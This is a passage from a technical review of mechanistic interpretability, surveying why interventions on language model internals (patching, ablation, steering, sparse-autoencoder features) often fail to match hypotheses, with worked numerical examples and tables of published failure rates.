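On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 chose did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Choosing neurons by number-related labels worked better than choosing at random, but far worse than choosing them by measured activity. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by activity accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So the MLP neurons carried the information, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones did. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

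The result shows that labels written from a neuron's inputs are an unreliable basis for choosing where to intervene, but many of the labels may still be correct. A neuron may respond to years, as its label states, but contribute to a task that nobody tested, or contribute too little to change an answer by itself.

### Attribution graphs

Each edge in an attribution graph is a prediction, so testing one graph could yield thousands of passes and failures. Ameisen and colleagues do not report how many predictions passed or failed. They describe their experiments as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations, and give two broader measurements.

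For the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. In the three examples they plot, relatively few pairs of features have a strong predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse.

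The 0.72 figure probably overstates the graphs' accuracy. The calculation ignores signs, so if a feature strengthened another that the graph predicted it would weaken, the prediction would still count as good. Frozen attention also makes part of the agreement almost automatic.

For the second measurement, the researchers disturbed the model and the corrected replacement model underlying the graph in the same way, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer after the disturbance, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however well their sizes match, so nearly all of the error at that layer comes from a difference in direction.

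The mismatch grows over later layers, and the sizes of the changes in the replacement model and the real model diverge drastically. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they predicted the sizes of the changes less accurately and the directions slightly less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the replacement model keeps the denominators for rescaling fixed, while the real model recalculates them. Predictions from a graph about effects many layers away therefore need testing more than predictions about the next layer.

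### The published figures side by side

Counts from 2026 are still scarce. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of how skills interfere with each other in language models, tested whether transplanting an internal state from a working case would restore the missing behaviour. In the smaller of the study's base models, the transplant restored the behaviour in 19 of 30 cases.

The table makes the results as comparable as possible. The entries from 2023 and 2024 are historical, because they cover older models and mostly older methods.

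| Study | Model | Unit tested | What counts as success | Number tested | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 (history) | GPT-2 XL | Groups of neurons chosen by label | Swaps change the answer as predicted, more often than with random neurons | Two tasks per concept | Most tasks |
| Shi and colleagues, 2024 (history) | GPT-2 small, toy models | Circuit | Passes a strict test | 12 tests on 4 circuits | 75% |
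| The same | The same | Circuit | Removal does more damage than removing a random part of the whole model | 4 | 25% |
| The same | The same | Circuit | Removal does more damage than removing random outside connections | 4 | 0% |
| Tan and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Llama 2 7B, Qwen 1.5 14B | Steering vector on one question | The model moves in the intended direction | 40 datasets | Almost 50% in several datasets |
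| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Steered response | Concept present, response relevant and fluent | 10,000 responses | 84–92%, by arithmetic |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | Anthropic model | Pair of features | No threshold, rank correlation of 0.72 | 20 prompts | Not reported |
| *When Skills Fail to Compose*, 2026 | Smaller base model | Transplanted state | The missing behaviour returns | 30 | 37% |

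Averaging the last column would be a mistake. Even pooling the three rows from Shi and colleagues gives ten failures in 20 tests, or 50%, which is not the failure rate of any test they ran. Pooling across studies is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues scored 10,000 responses with SAE features (500 labels, four layers, five instructions), so a pooled rate weighted by the number of tests would almost entirely reflect their results. Weighting every study equally would count a study of four circuits as much as one of 2,000 features.

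The failure rates expected by chance also differ. A vector unrelated to a behaviour would still shift the model's answers in the intended direction on about half of the questions, so a 50% failure rate on direction is about what chance would produce. A 50% failure rate on equivalence would be far better than chance, because a random set of connections would almost never match the full model.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* warns against combining counts even within a single study. One of its analyses had a success rate of 63%, while another, which looked for a common site behind the lost behaviour, succeeded in seven of 39 cases (18%). The second tested a more specific hypothesis, but the paper rejects a comparison of the two rates because the first was based on the accuracy of the generated text and the second on the difference in logits for the first digit. It adds that a successful transplant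 shows what the intervention can do, but not necessarily how the behaviour normally fails.

### Forty invented interventions

An invented example shows how much the criterion for a match can alone change the failure rate. Suppose a researcher suppresses 40 features one at a time, after predicting how far each suppression will lower the logit of the model's answer. For each suppression, she also lists some unrelated features that should stay roughly the same.

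One feature should lower the logit by 2.0 and lowers it by 0.7, which is the right direction but much too small a change. Another should also lower it by 2.0 and lowers it by 1.8, but an unrelated feature loses 40% of its strength. A third raises the logit. The results for all 40 are:

| Criterion | Passed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logit falls | 34 | 6 | 15% |
| It also falls by between half and twice the predicted amount | 22 | 18 | 45% |
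| In addition, no listed unrelated feature changes by more than 10% | 12 | 28 | 70% |

All the rows describe the same model and the same experiment. The researcher could accurately report either that 85% of her interventions worked or that 70% failed. The limits of "half to twice" and 10% are also choices, and slightly wider limits would move several features from one column to the other.

These differences are too large for the sample size to explain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 6–30% for the first criterion and 53–83% for the last. But these intervals assume 40 independent tests. If all 40 features came from four prompts, one badly reconstructed prompt could cause ten failures at once, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

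The most useful report would give the predicted and measured change for every feature, along with the side effects. Readers could then apply their own criterion for a match, and a later survey could recalculate the results of all the studies using the same criterion.

### Cases that never reach the count

A published rate covers only the interventions that researchers ran and chose to report. If the researcher in the example described eight of her 40 features in detail, she would probably pick the clearest. If seven of those eight met every criterion, a reader would see a failure rate of 12.5%.

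Circuit-tracing researchers start selecting cases before they run any interventions. The Anthropic team found the tracing results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and interventions on the rest might fail more often.

Other studies chose favourable cases on purpose. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests several methods in simple, easily measured settings and describes the results as a kind of upper bound on how well the methods work. Huang and colleagues sampled only from the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident, which makes their poor results more worrying. Shi and colleagues tested circuits that were already well known, so these are unlikely to be typical either. Wu and colleagues sampled their labels from a long public list, and Tan and colleagues picked many of their datasets at random within categories, so their rates are better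 guides to what a researcher would find with an arbitrary feature or behaviour.

Few interventions have tested hypotheses about behaviours that develop over a long response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token. These longer behaviours are much harder to isolate, so there are few specific hypotheses about them to test.

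Some of the successes may also be mismatches. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted extra pathways in GPT-2 and other models, then looked for interventions that produced the predicted answer only because of those pathways. These interventions count as successes by the usual criterion. The paper identified them by removing the planted pathways and checking whether the answer changed.

They also tested for warning signs that someone who didn't know about the planted pathways could use. Among successful interventions, two measures of whether the intervention had put the activation into an unusual state did no better than chance. This is plausibly because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the model's decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one. Measures based on later layers did better, and adding a causal test worked best. For three of the types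 of planted pathway, that method ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time.

Nobody knows how often this happens in models without planted pathways. Where it does happen, counting mismatches by the final answer alone will understate how often they occur.

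## Mismatches caused by the intervention itself

When the result of an intervention doesn't match a hypothesis, the hypothesis may still be right. The intervention may have put the model into a state it never reaches on real text, later layers may have compensated for what was removed, or another component may have been doing the same job. Interventions can also produce the predicted result when the hypothesis is wrong.

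### Activations the model never produces

Patching can create abnormal activations even when every inserted value comes from a real activation. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such activations divergent. They prove that some swap of this kind produces an activation outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

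Three common intervention methods produced activations that differed more from normal ones than normal ones did from each other. The methods were adding the average difference between two classes, inserting SAE reconstructions, and making interchange interventions along learned directions.

Divergence is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. It becomes a problem when it switches on a hidden pathway, which is a unit or circuit that stays silent on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network of three ReLU units that answers "A" when the units' outputs add up to more than zero:

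| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B example plus the average A–B difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B example plus the same difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention turns both B examples into A, as predicted. But it works on the first only by activating unit 3, which no normal example does, so that success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

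Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units switch on, and also moving the altered activation to the nearest point between normal A examples to see whether the effect survives. The second check is too strict for this network. It moves both altered activations to the average of the two A examples, where all three units are at zero. The effect therefore disappears even for the second B example, which used only a normal unit.

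Language models have too many units for anyone to inspect each one, so a distance measure is more practical. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal ones. By default it flags any activation with D above 2. That threshold is far too low for a long activation, because normally distributed activations with d dimensions have a typical distance of about √d, or 64 for 4,096 dimensions. A better threshold would be the distance that 99% of unaltered activations stay within, measured on new text.

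*reward-lens* also cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, but their examples of hidden pathways are synthetic and provide no such fraction. They partly address the problem for interchange interventions by penalising divergence while searching for the directions to swap. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In synthetic tasks, directions with less divergence also worked better on classes not used in the search. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence does not rule out a hidden pathway.

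### Activation plateaus

A change to an activation can also be too small to show an effect. Heimersheim and Mendel gradually moved GPT-2's activations away from their normal values. The output hardly changed at first, then changed quickly past a certain distance. The region around a normal activation where the output hardly changes is called an activation plateau.

Suppose a feature has strength 6 and the plateau ends at a distance of 8. Setting the feature to zero moves the activation by 6, which leaves it on the plateau, so the output stays the same. Reversing the feature moves the activation by 12, past the plateau, and the output changes sharply. This could be another reason why Ameisen and colleagues often saw an effect when they reversed features but not when they set them to zero.

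A plateau appears on a graph of effect against steering strength as a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The same graph for an unrelated direction shows whether the rise depends on the feature's meaning.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component can also have a small effect because later parts of the model respond to its absence. To detect this, researchers compare two measures. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect of removing it is the change in that logit when the rest of the model runs as usual. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap:

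self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Take an attention head that adds 2.0 to a logit of 13.2. A researcher removes it and expects the logit to fall by 2.0, but it falls by only 0.6. Self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so the later computation has replaced 70% of what the head contributed. With invented numbers for the other parts, the 1.4 could arise like this:

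| Contribution to the logit | Normal run | Head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later neurons that partly cancel the head | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A later head that takes over | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Sum before the final rescaling | 13.2 | 12.0 | −1.2 |
| Final rescaling, 5% stronger | – | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Logit | 13.2 | 12.6 | −0.6 |

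The rescaling comes from the model's last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution grows.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer's direct effect changed. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. This compensation is called the Hydra effect.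 Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less after such replacements.

In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation matched the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the only reason models learn to compensate, though earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

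Rushing and Nanda extended the test to individual heads and ordinary text in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a head that had supported the correct token made that token more likely. Researchers therefore can't correct a measured effect by assuming that 70% of every head's effect is repaired.

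The final rescaling alone made up for roughly 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide. The amount also depends on how the researcher removes the head. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the rescaling's divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

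Some of the rest came from a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. When one head was removed from Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

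Self-repair appears as a large direct effect with a small total effect. To confirm it, a researcher can repeat the ablation with all later components and the final divisor frozen at their normal values. In the example above, the logit should then fall by the full 2.0. Unfreezing the later parts one group at a time shows which ones offset the other 1.4.

Whether the original result counts as a mismatch depends on what the hypothesis claimed. The claim that this head adds 2.0 to the answer's logit is correct, but the claim that the model needs this head to give the answer is mostly wrong. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a smaller problem when the aim is only to find a circuit's components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

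Layers may also counteract each other without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If two such contributions have the same length, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one.

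Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next layer's response by changing the strength of the first layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. When they made the contribution stronger, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, most clearly in early layers.

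They also calculated how a layer responds to a small push along each direction. For many of the fifty directions most prominent in the previous layer's contribution, the response was about −1, which means that the layer removes the push completely. For others it was about +0.5. These fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so the results describe a small part of the contribution.

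Patrawala and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this with steering, that such corrections could explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, up to ten times a feature's highest normal value in the work of Templeton and colleagues. The effect was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the plateaus there. Researchers can check for it by measuring how much of a steering vector remains in the residual stream one layer later.

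### Redundant components

Two components may also supply the same information all the time, so that removing just one has no effect. Suppose the model answers correctly if either head A or head B provides a name. A researcher who removes one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both makes the model answer incorrectly.

Comparing B's direct effect before and after A is removed helps distinguish this from self-repair. The effect stays the same if B was already contributing fully, and rises if B takes over only after A's removal.

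The Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 has main heads that copy the correct name and "backup" heads that take over when a researcher removes the main ones. The two groups are less distinct than the word "backup" implies, since Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names in other text during normal runs. When they gave the backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, the backup heads started copying names on this task too. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the main heads usually process first.

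Restoring components can reveal redundancy that removing them hides. The researcher alters the prompt so that the model gives the wrong answer, then puts back one component's activation from the original prompt. If components A and B are redundant, restoring either one is enough to recover the answer. A small effect from removal combined with a large effect from restoration is therefore a sign of redundancy. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes removal as a test of whether an activation is necessary and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient.

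GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing every pair means testing 10,296 pairs, and larger groups may also be redundant. Patching many random subsets takes less computation. For each component, we compare the average damage when it is in the subset with the average damage when it is not. Suppose each component has probability p of being in a subset, and A and B can fully replace each other. Patching A then does damage only if B is in the subset too, so the difference for A is p times the damage from patching both. If p = 0.1, the difference is a tenth of that damage, whereas patching A alone would do none. A larger p makes the redundancy easier to detect but disturbs more of the model at once.

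### Effects that saturate or cancel

A large internal change may barely affect the output if a later step is already near its limit. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and one leads by 10 logits. Removing a component that supplied half of this lead cuts it to 5 logits, but lowers the token's probability only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Comparing the effect in logits and in probabilities is therefore a simple check for saturation at the output.

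Saturation causes more trouble when researchers estimate patching effects instead of measuring them. A long prompt can have billions of neuron activations, and patching each one requires a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the slope of the output score at its normal value:

estimated effect = (patched value − normal value) × slope at the normal value

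Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this estimate can miss important components. The first involves attention, where the model turns scores into weights between 0 and 1. For a choice between two tokens, a score of 8 gives a weight of 0.9997, where the curve is almost flat. If patching lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the slope at 8 predicts a fall of 0.003, more than 260 times too small. Recalculating the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the later steps avoids this error and takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

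The second is cancellation, which can occur when a component raises the answer's logit directly but lowers it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +5.35 and the indirect effect is −4.35, for a total of +1.00. If the slope overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 20%, the estimated indirect effect is −5.22 and the estimated total is +0.13, which is 87% too low.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia 12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with replacement values from one about Beijing and China. Of the three worst misses they highlight, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which suggests strong cancellation. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. To correct for cancellation, they recalculate the estimates while blocking the slopes through one layer at a time, then average the sizes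 of the results. When the layer responsible for the cancellation is blocked, the component's effect shows up in the estimate. The correction helped less on larger sets of prompts because cancellation tended to be specific to particular prompts.

These two failures come from the estimate, and patching the component directly would reveal its total effect. Researchers who use attribution patching should therefore patch a sample of the components it ranks as unimportant. Kramár and colleagues go further by patching random subsets of components to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component the estimate missed. This calculation assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up, so redundancy between components can make it less reliable.

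Direct patching measures only the sum of effects, so it cannot reveal two large effects that cancel. Holding later layers at their normal values separates the direct effect from the rest. Effects can also cancel between prompts, as they partly did for the steering vectors that Tan and colleagues tested. Reporting the average size of the effect, ignoring sign, alongside the ordinary average reveals this cancellation.

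### Scores that depend on the ablation method

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the score depends heavily on how they do this. They identify six choices:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or single neurons;
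- whether to change a part's whole output, one connection or a full path;
- the replacement value;
- the tokens at which to make the change;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

The paper lists two to four options for each choice, which makes 384 combinations, although some would not make sense. The seven earlier studies it compares each used a different combination.

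The replacement value affects the score because it determines what the circuit has to do. In the Mary and John task, to use invented numbers, the circuit might add 5 to the logit of the correct name while a component outside it adds 3 to every name on every prompt, so the full model gives the correct name a logit of 8. Mean ablation keeps the logit at 8 because the outside component's contribution never varies within the task, while zero ablation removes that contribution and lowers the logit to 5.

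| Score | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct name, as a share of the full model's | 8/8 = 100% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Lead over the other name, as a share of the full model's | 5/5 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |

The circuit picks the right name but does not determine that a name should come next. Zero ablation with the first score tests both abilities, while the other three combinations test only the choice of name. The 63% and 100% results are both correct because they measure different things.

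The original Mary and John circuit specifies connections between heads, but its discoverers tested it by replacing whole heads. When a researcher restores a circuit's heads in a damaged run, information from the original prompt can also leave those heads through connections that the circuit excludes, so the circuit may score well partly because of those connections. Replacing the excluded connections one by one would prevent this.

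A circuit that passes with one method and fails with another is the typical sign of this problem. For example, Shi and colleagues got different results when they used zeros than when they used values from altered prompts. Researchers should choose the method that fits the claim, specify all six choices and the score, and repeat the test with at least one other reasonable method. If the results differ, they should identify which information one method removed and the other left in place, because the average of the two scores has no clear meaning.

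### False confirmation from a dormant pathway

Patching can also confirm a wrong hypothesis. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe an illusion that can arise when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. It combines two directions that could not produce the effect separately:

- A disconnected direction d varies with the property under study, but later layers ignore it.
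- A dormant direction m can change the output, but hardly varies on normal inputs.

Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between d and m, v = (d + m)/√2, and the source and base activations differ by 6 along d and by 0 along m. Their difference along v is 6/√2, so the patch adds (6/√2)v = 3d + 3m to the base activation. The 3d has no effect on later layers, but the 3m changes the output. The model behaves as if the researcher had changed the property, although in normal runs the property never affects the output through this route.

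| What the researcher patches | Change along d | Change along m | Output changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d only | 6 | 0 | No |
| m only | 0 | 0 | No |
| d and m together, or the whole activation | 6 | 0 | No |
| The combined direction v | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The warning sign is that patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it. Researchers can test for this problem by removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore and patching along the rest. If the effect disappears, it depended on the removed part.

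Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in real models, both on the Mary and John task and in factual recall. They also present a case on the Mary and John task where the method succeeded after earlier circuit analysis had indicated where to look. Their work on facts offers a reason why researchers can sometimes edit a fact in a layer that doesn't normally store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. The proposed check could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

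The objection is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because later layers do not use part of it. A search that rewards only the right output does not penalize such parts, and a sound direction may contain some. But if the direction has no effect once the unused part is removed, it is poor evidence of how the model normally computes the answer, though it can still be useful for controlling the model.

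A measure of divergence should in principle detect the illusion, because the patch moves the activation along a direction in which it normally varies very little. If the normal standard deviation along m is 0.1, a shift of 3 is 30 standard deviations. But the check may fail in practice, as similar measures did with the planted pathways in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Researchers should therefore also patch the whole component and test the direction with its disconnected part removed.

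## Mismatches caused by badly learned or badly labelled features

A well-designed intervention can still fail because the dictionary entry it changes does not match the feature the model uses. Even if the model's features are clean directions, training the dictionary may spread one feature over several entries or mix several in one entry. An entry that does match a feature can also have the wrong label.

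### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several specific entries, such as "algebra" and "geometry", where a smaller one has a single entry for maths. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one entry fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A researcher who removed only one entry would leave the model's information about the other kind of token intact.

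To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the k entries that best identify a concept, then increased k. They counted a split whenever one more entry raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Going from one entry to two raised the score sharply for "starts with L" but hardly changed it for "starts with N". Once researchers know which entries share a concept, they can intervene on the whole group.

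Absorption is harder to notice because a general entry exists and its label looks right, but the entry fails to fire in some cases where a more specific entry already includes its direction. Suppose the model represents the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S as two perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary can reconstruct this with two entries of strength 1, for a total of 2. It can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" entry and leave the general entry inactive. The combined direction, rescaled to length 1, needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a penalty on total strength favours the combined entry, as does a limit on the number of active entries.

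Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial activations made from four features. When the features occurred independently, a dictionary with four entries recovered them all. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the general feature's entry stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The direction of the specific feature's entry became a mixture of the two features' directions.

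They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, with prompts that ask for a word's first letter. In a layer-3 dictionary, entry 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Instead, entry 1085 fires on "short" and its variants. Entry 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) for "starts with S". This is about a fifth of entry 6510's similarity, but entry 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction.

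Removing entry 1085, the "short" entry, reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other entry. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of entry 1085, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. The spelling information therefore came from the "short" entry. Testing entry 6510 on this word would show no effect, while removing the "short" entry would unexpectedly harm the model's spelling.

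The check is to find inputs that a probe classifies correctly but the general entry misses, then ablate the other active entries on those inputs. Chanin and colleagues count an absorption when one entry has a clearly larger effect than the rest and its direction overlaps with the probe's:

absorption rate = number of absorptions ÷ number of inputs the probe correctly identifies as having the feature

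"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model dictionary it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several entries together replace the general entry or where the general entry fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to a later token. First letters are unusually easy to test because anyone can check the answer. For a concept such as deception, a researcher would first have to build a reliable probe.

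### Hedging

If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the entry it learns will contain some of both. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this to the squared error, which is lower when the dictionary reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs only one perfectly.

In one of their examples, a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with a child feature on another 10%. The child never occurs alone. If the two features are perpendicular and have length 1, a single entry that points exactly along the parent has an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17° towards the child lowers the error to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the tilted entry fires on the same inputs as the untilted one.

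The table shows what an intervention on the parent's entry would subtract from the activation in this example. The absorption row assumes a dictionary with room for both features.

| Dictionary | Only the parent is present | Parent and child are present |
|---|---|---|
| One clean entry for each feature | 1 parent | 1 parent |
| Absorption | 1 parent | Nothing |
| Hedging | 0.92 parent, 0.28 child | 1.19 parent, 0.36 child |

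With hedging, removing the parent's entry also pushes the child to −0.28 on inputs where the child was absent. Hedging therefore typically causes a small side effect on a related concept. If two features tend to exclude each other, the entry for one contains a negative amount of the other, so strengthening that entry suppresses the other feature.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 entries to a trained dictionary, then trained both it and an unmodified copy further. If the old entries contained parts of features that the new ones now represent, the old directions should lose those parts. They subtracted the overlap expected from 64 random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 entries or fewer, but those with 65,536 still had some. In one case, the new entry represented stylesheets in web pages, and the old entry that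 changed most represented "rel", an attribute that pages use mainly to link to stylesheets.

A researcher who suspects hedging can repeat the intervention with a wider dictionary and see whether the side effect shrinks. However, a wider dictionary tends to have more absorption, so the side effect may disappear while the general entry fails to activate on new inputs where it should.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

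Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the entries of two dictionaries once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, matching the directions as closely as possible each time. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

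Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 entries each, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active entries lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation strength were more consistent than TopK ones.

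Many of the unshared entries had good labels. One seemed to represent abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it fired. The closest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a quite different label. A readable entry may therefore belong to only one of many possible ways to divide up the activations.

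The dictionaries may still agree on something larger than single entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. An average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, by a looser criterion that compares only decoder directions. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. They also fired less often, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

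The unstable entries also lay in similar regions of activation space in every run. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. In that case, suppressing one unstable entry removes a mixture that no single entry in the other dictionary represents, and the experiment will not replicate. Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment with dictionaries trained from other seeds. If the entry has no match, they can intervene on the whole space that the unstable entries span and test whether that effect replicates. Comparing Gemma Scope dictionaries with each other does not test this because, according to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind started all of them from the same seed.

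Reconstruction scores do not show whether a dictionary's entries are badly learned. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference's with 5 million tokens, but only 2% of entries closely matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data did not consistently reduce absorption, which is unsurprising if the training objective favours it. Two runs can also make the same absorption mistake, so an entry that appears in both may still be wrong.

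### Dense features

A dense feature is active on a large share of tokens. Sparse training handles such features badly because a dictionary entry for one adds to the sparsity penalty almost everywhere. One result is absorption, which reduces the penalty by letting a general entry fire less often.

Part of a feature can also end up in b, the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. In an experiment with a single entry, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that a feature that had no entry of its own and occurred on 20% of inputs with strength 1 appeared in b with strength 0.2. This reduces the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. But no entry controls that part of the reconstruction, so setting every entry to zero would leave it in place.

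An entry that does represent a dense feature can still have a misleading label. Suppose it fires on 40% of tokens, but its twenty strongest examples are all legal documents. The label "legal text" would describe only its strongest activations, and suppressing the entry would affect nearly every document. Reporting how often each entry fires would reveal the problem, and so would labelling entries from examples of every strength. *Resurrecting the Salmon*, for instance, ranks an entry's activations by strength and draws examples evenly from each tenth. Frequent firing is not a fault in itself. In the Pythia experiment, the entries that fired most often were among those that all nine dictionaries shared.

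### Labels that fit only some inputs

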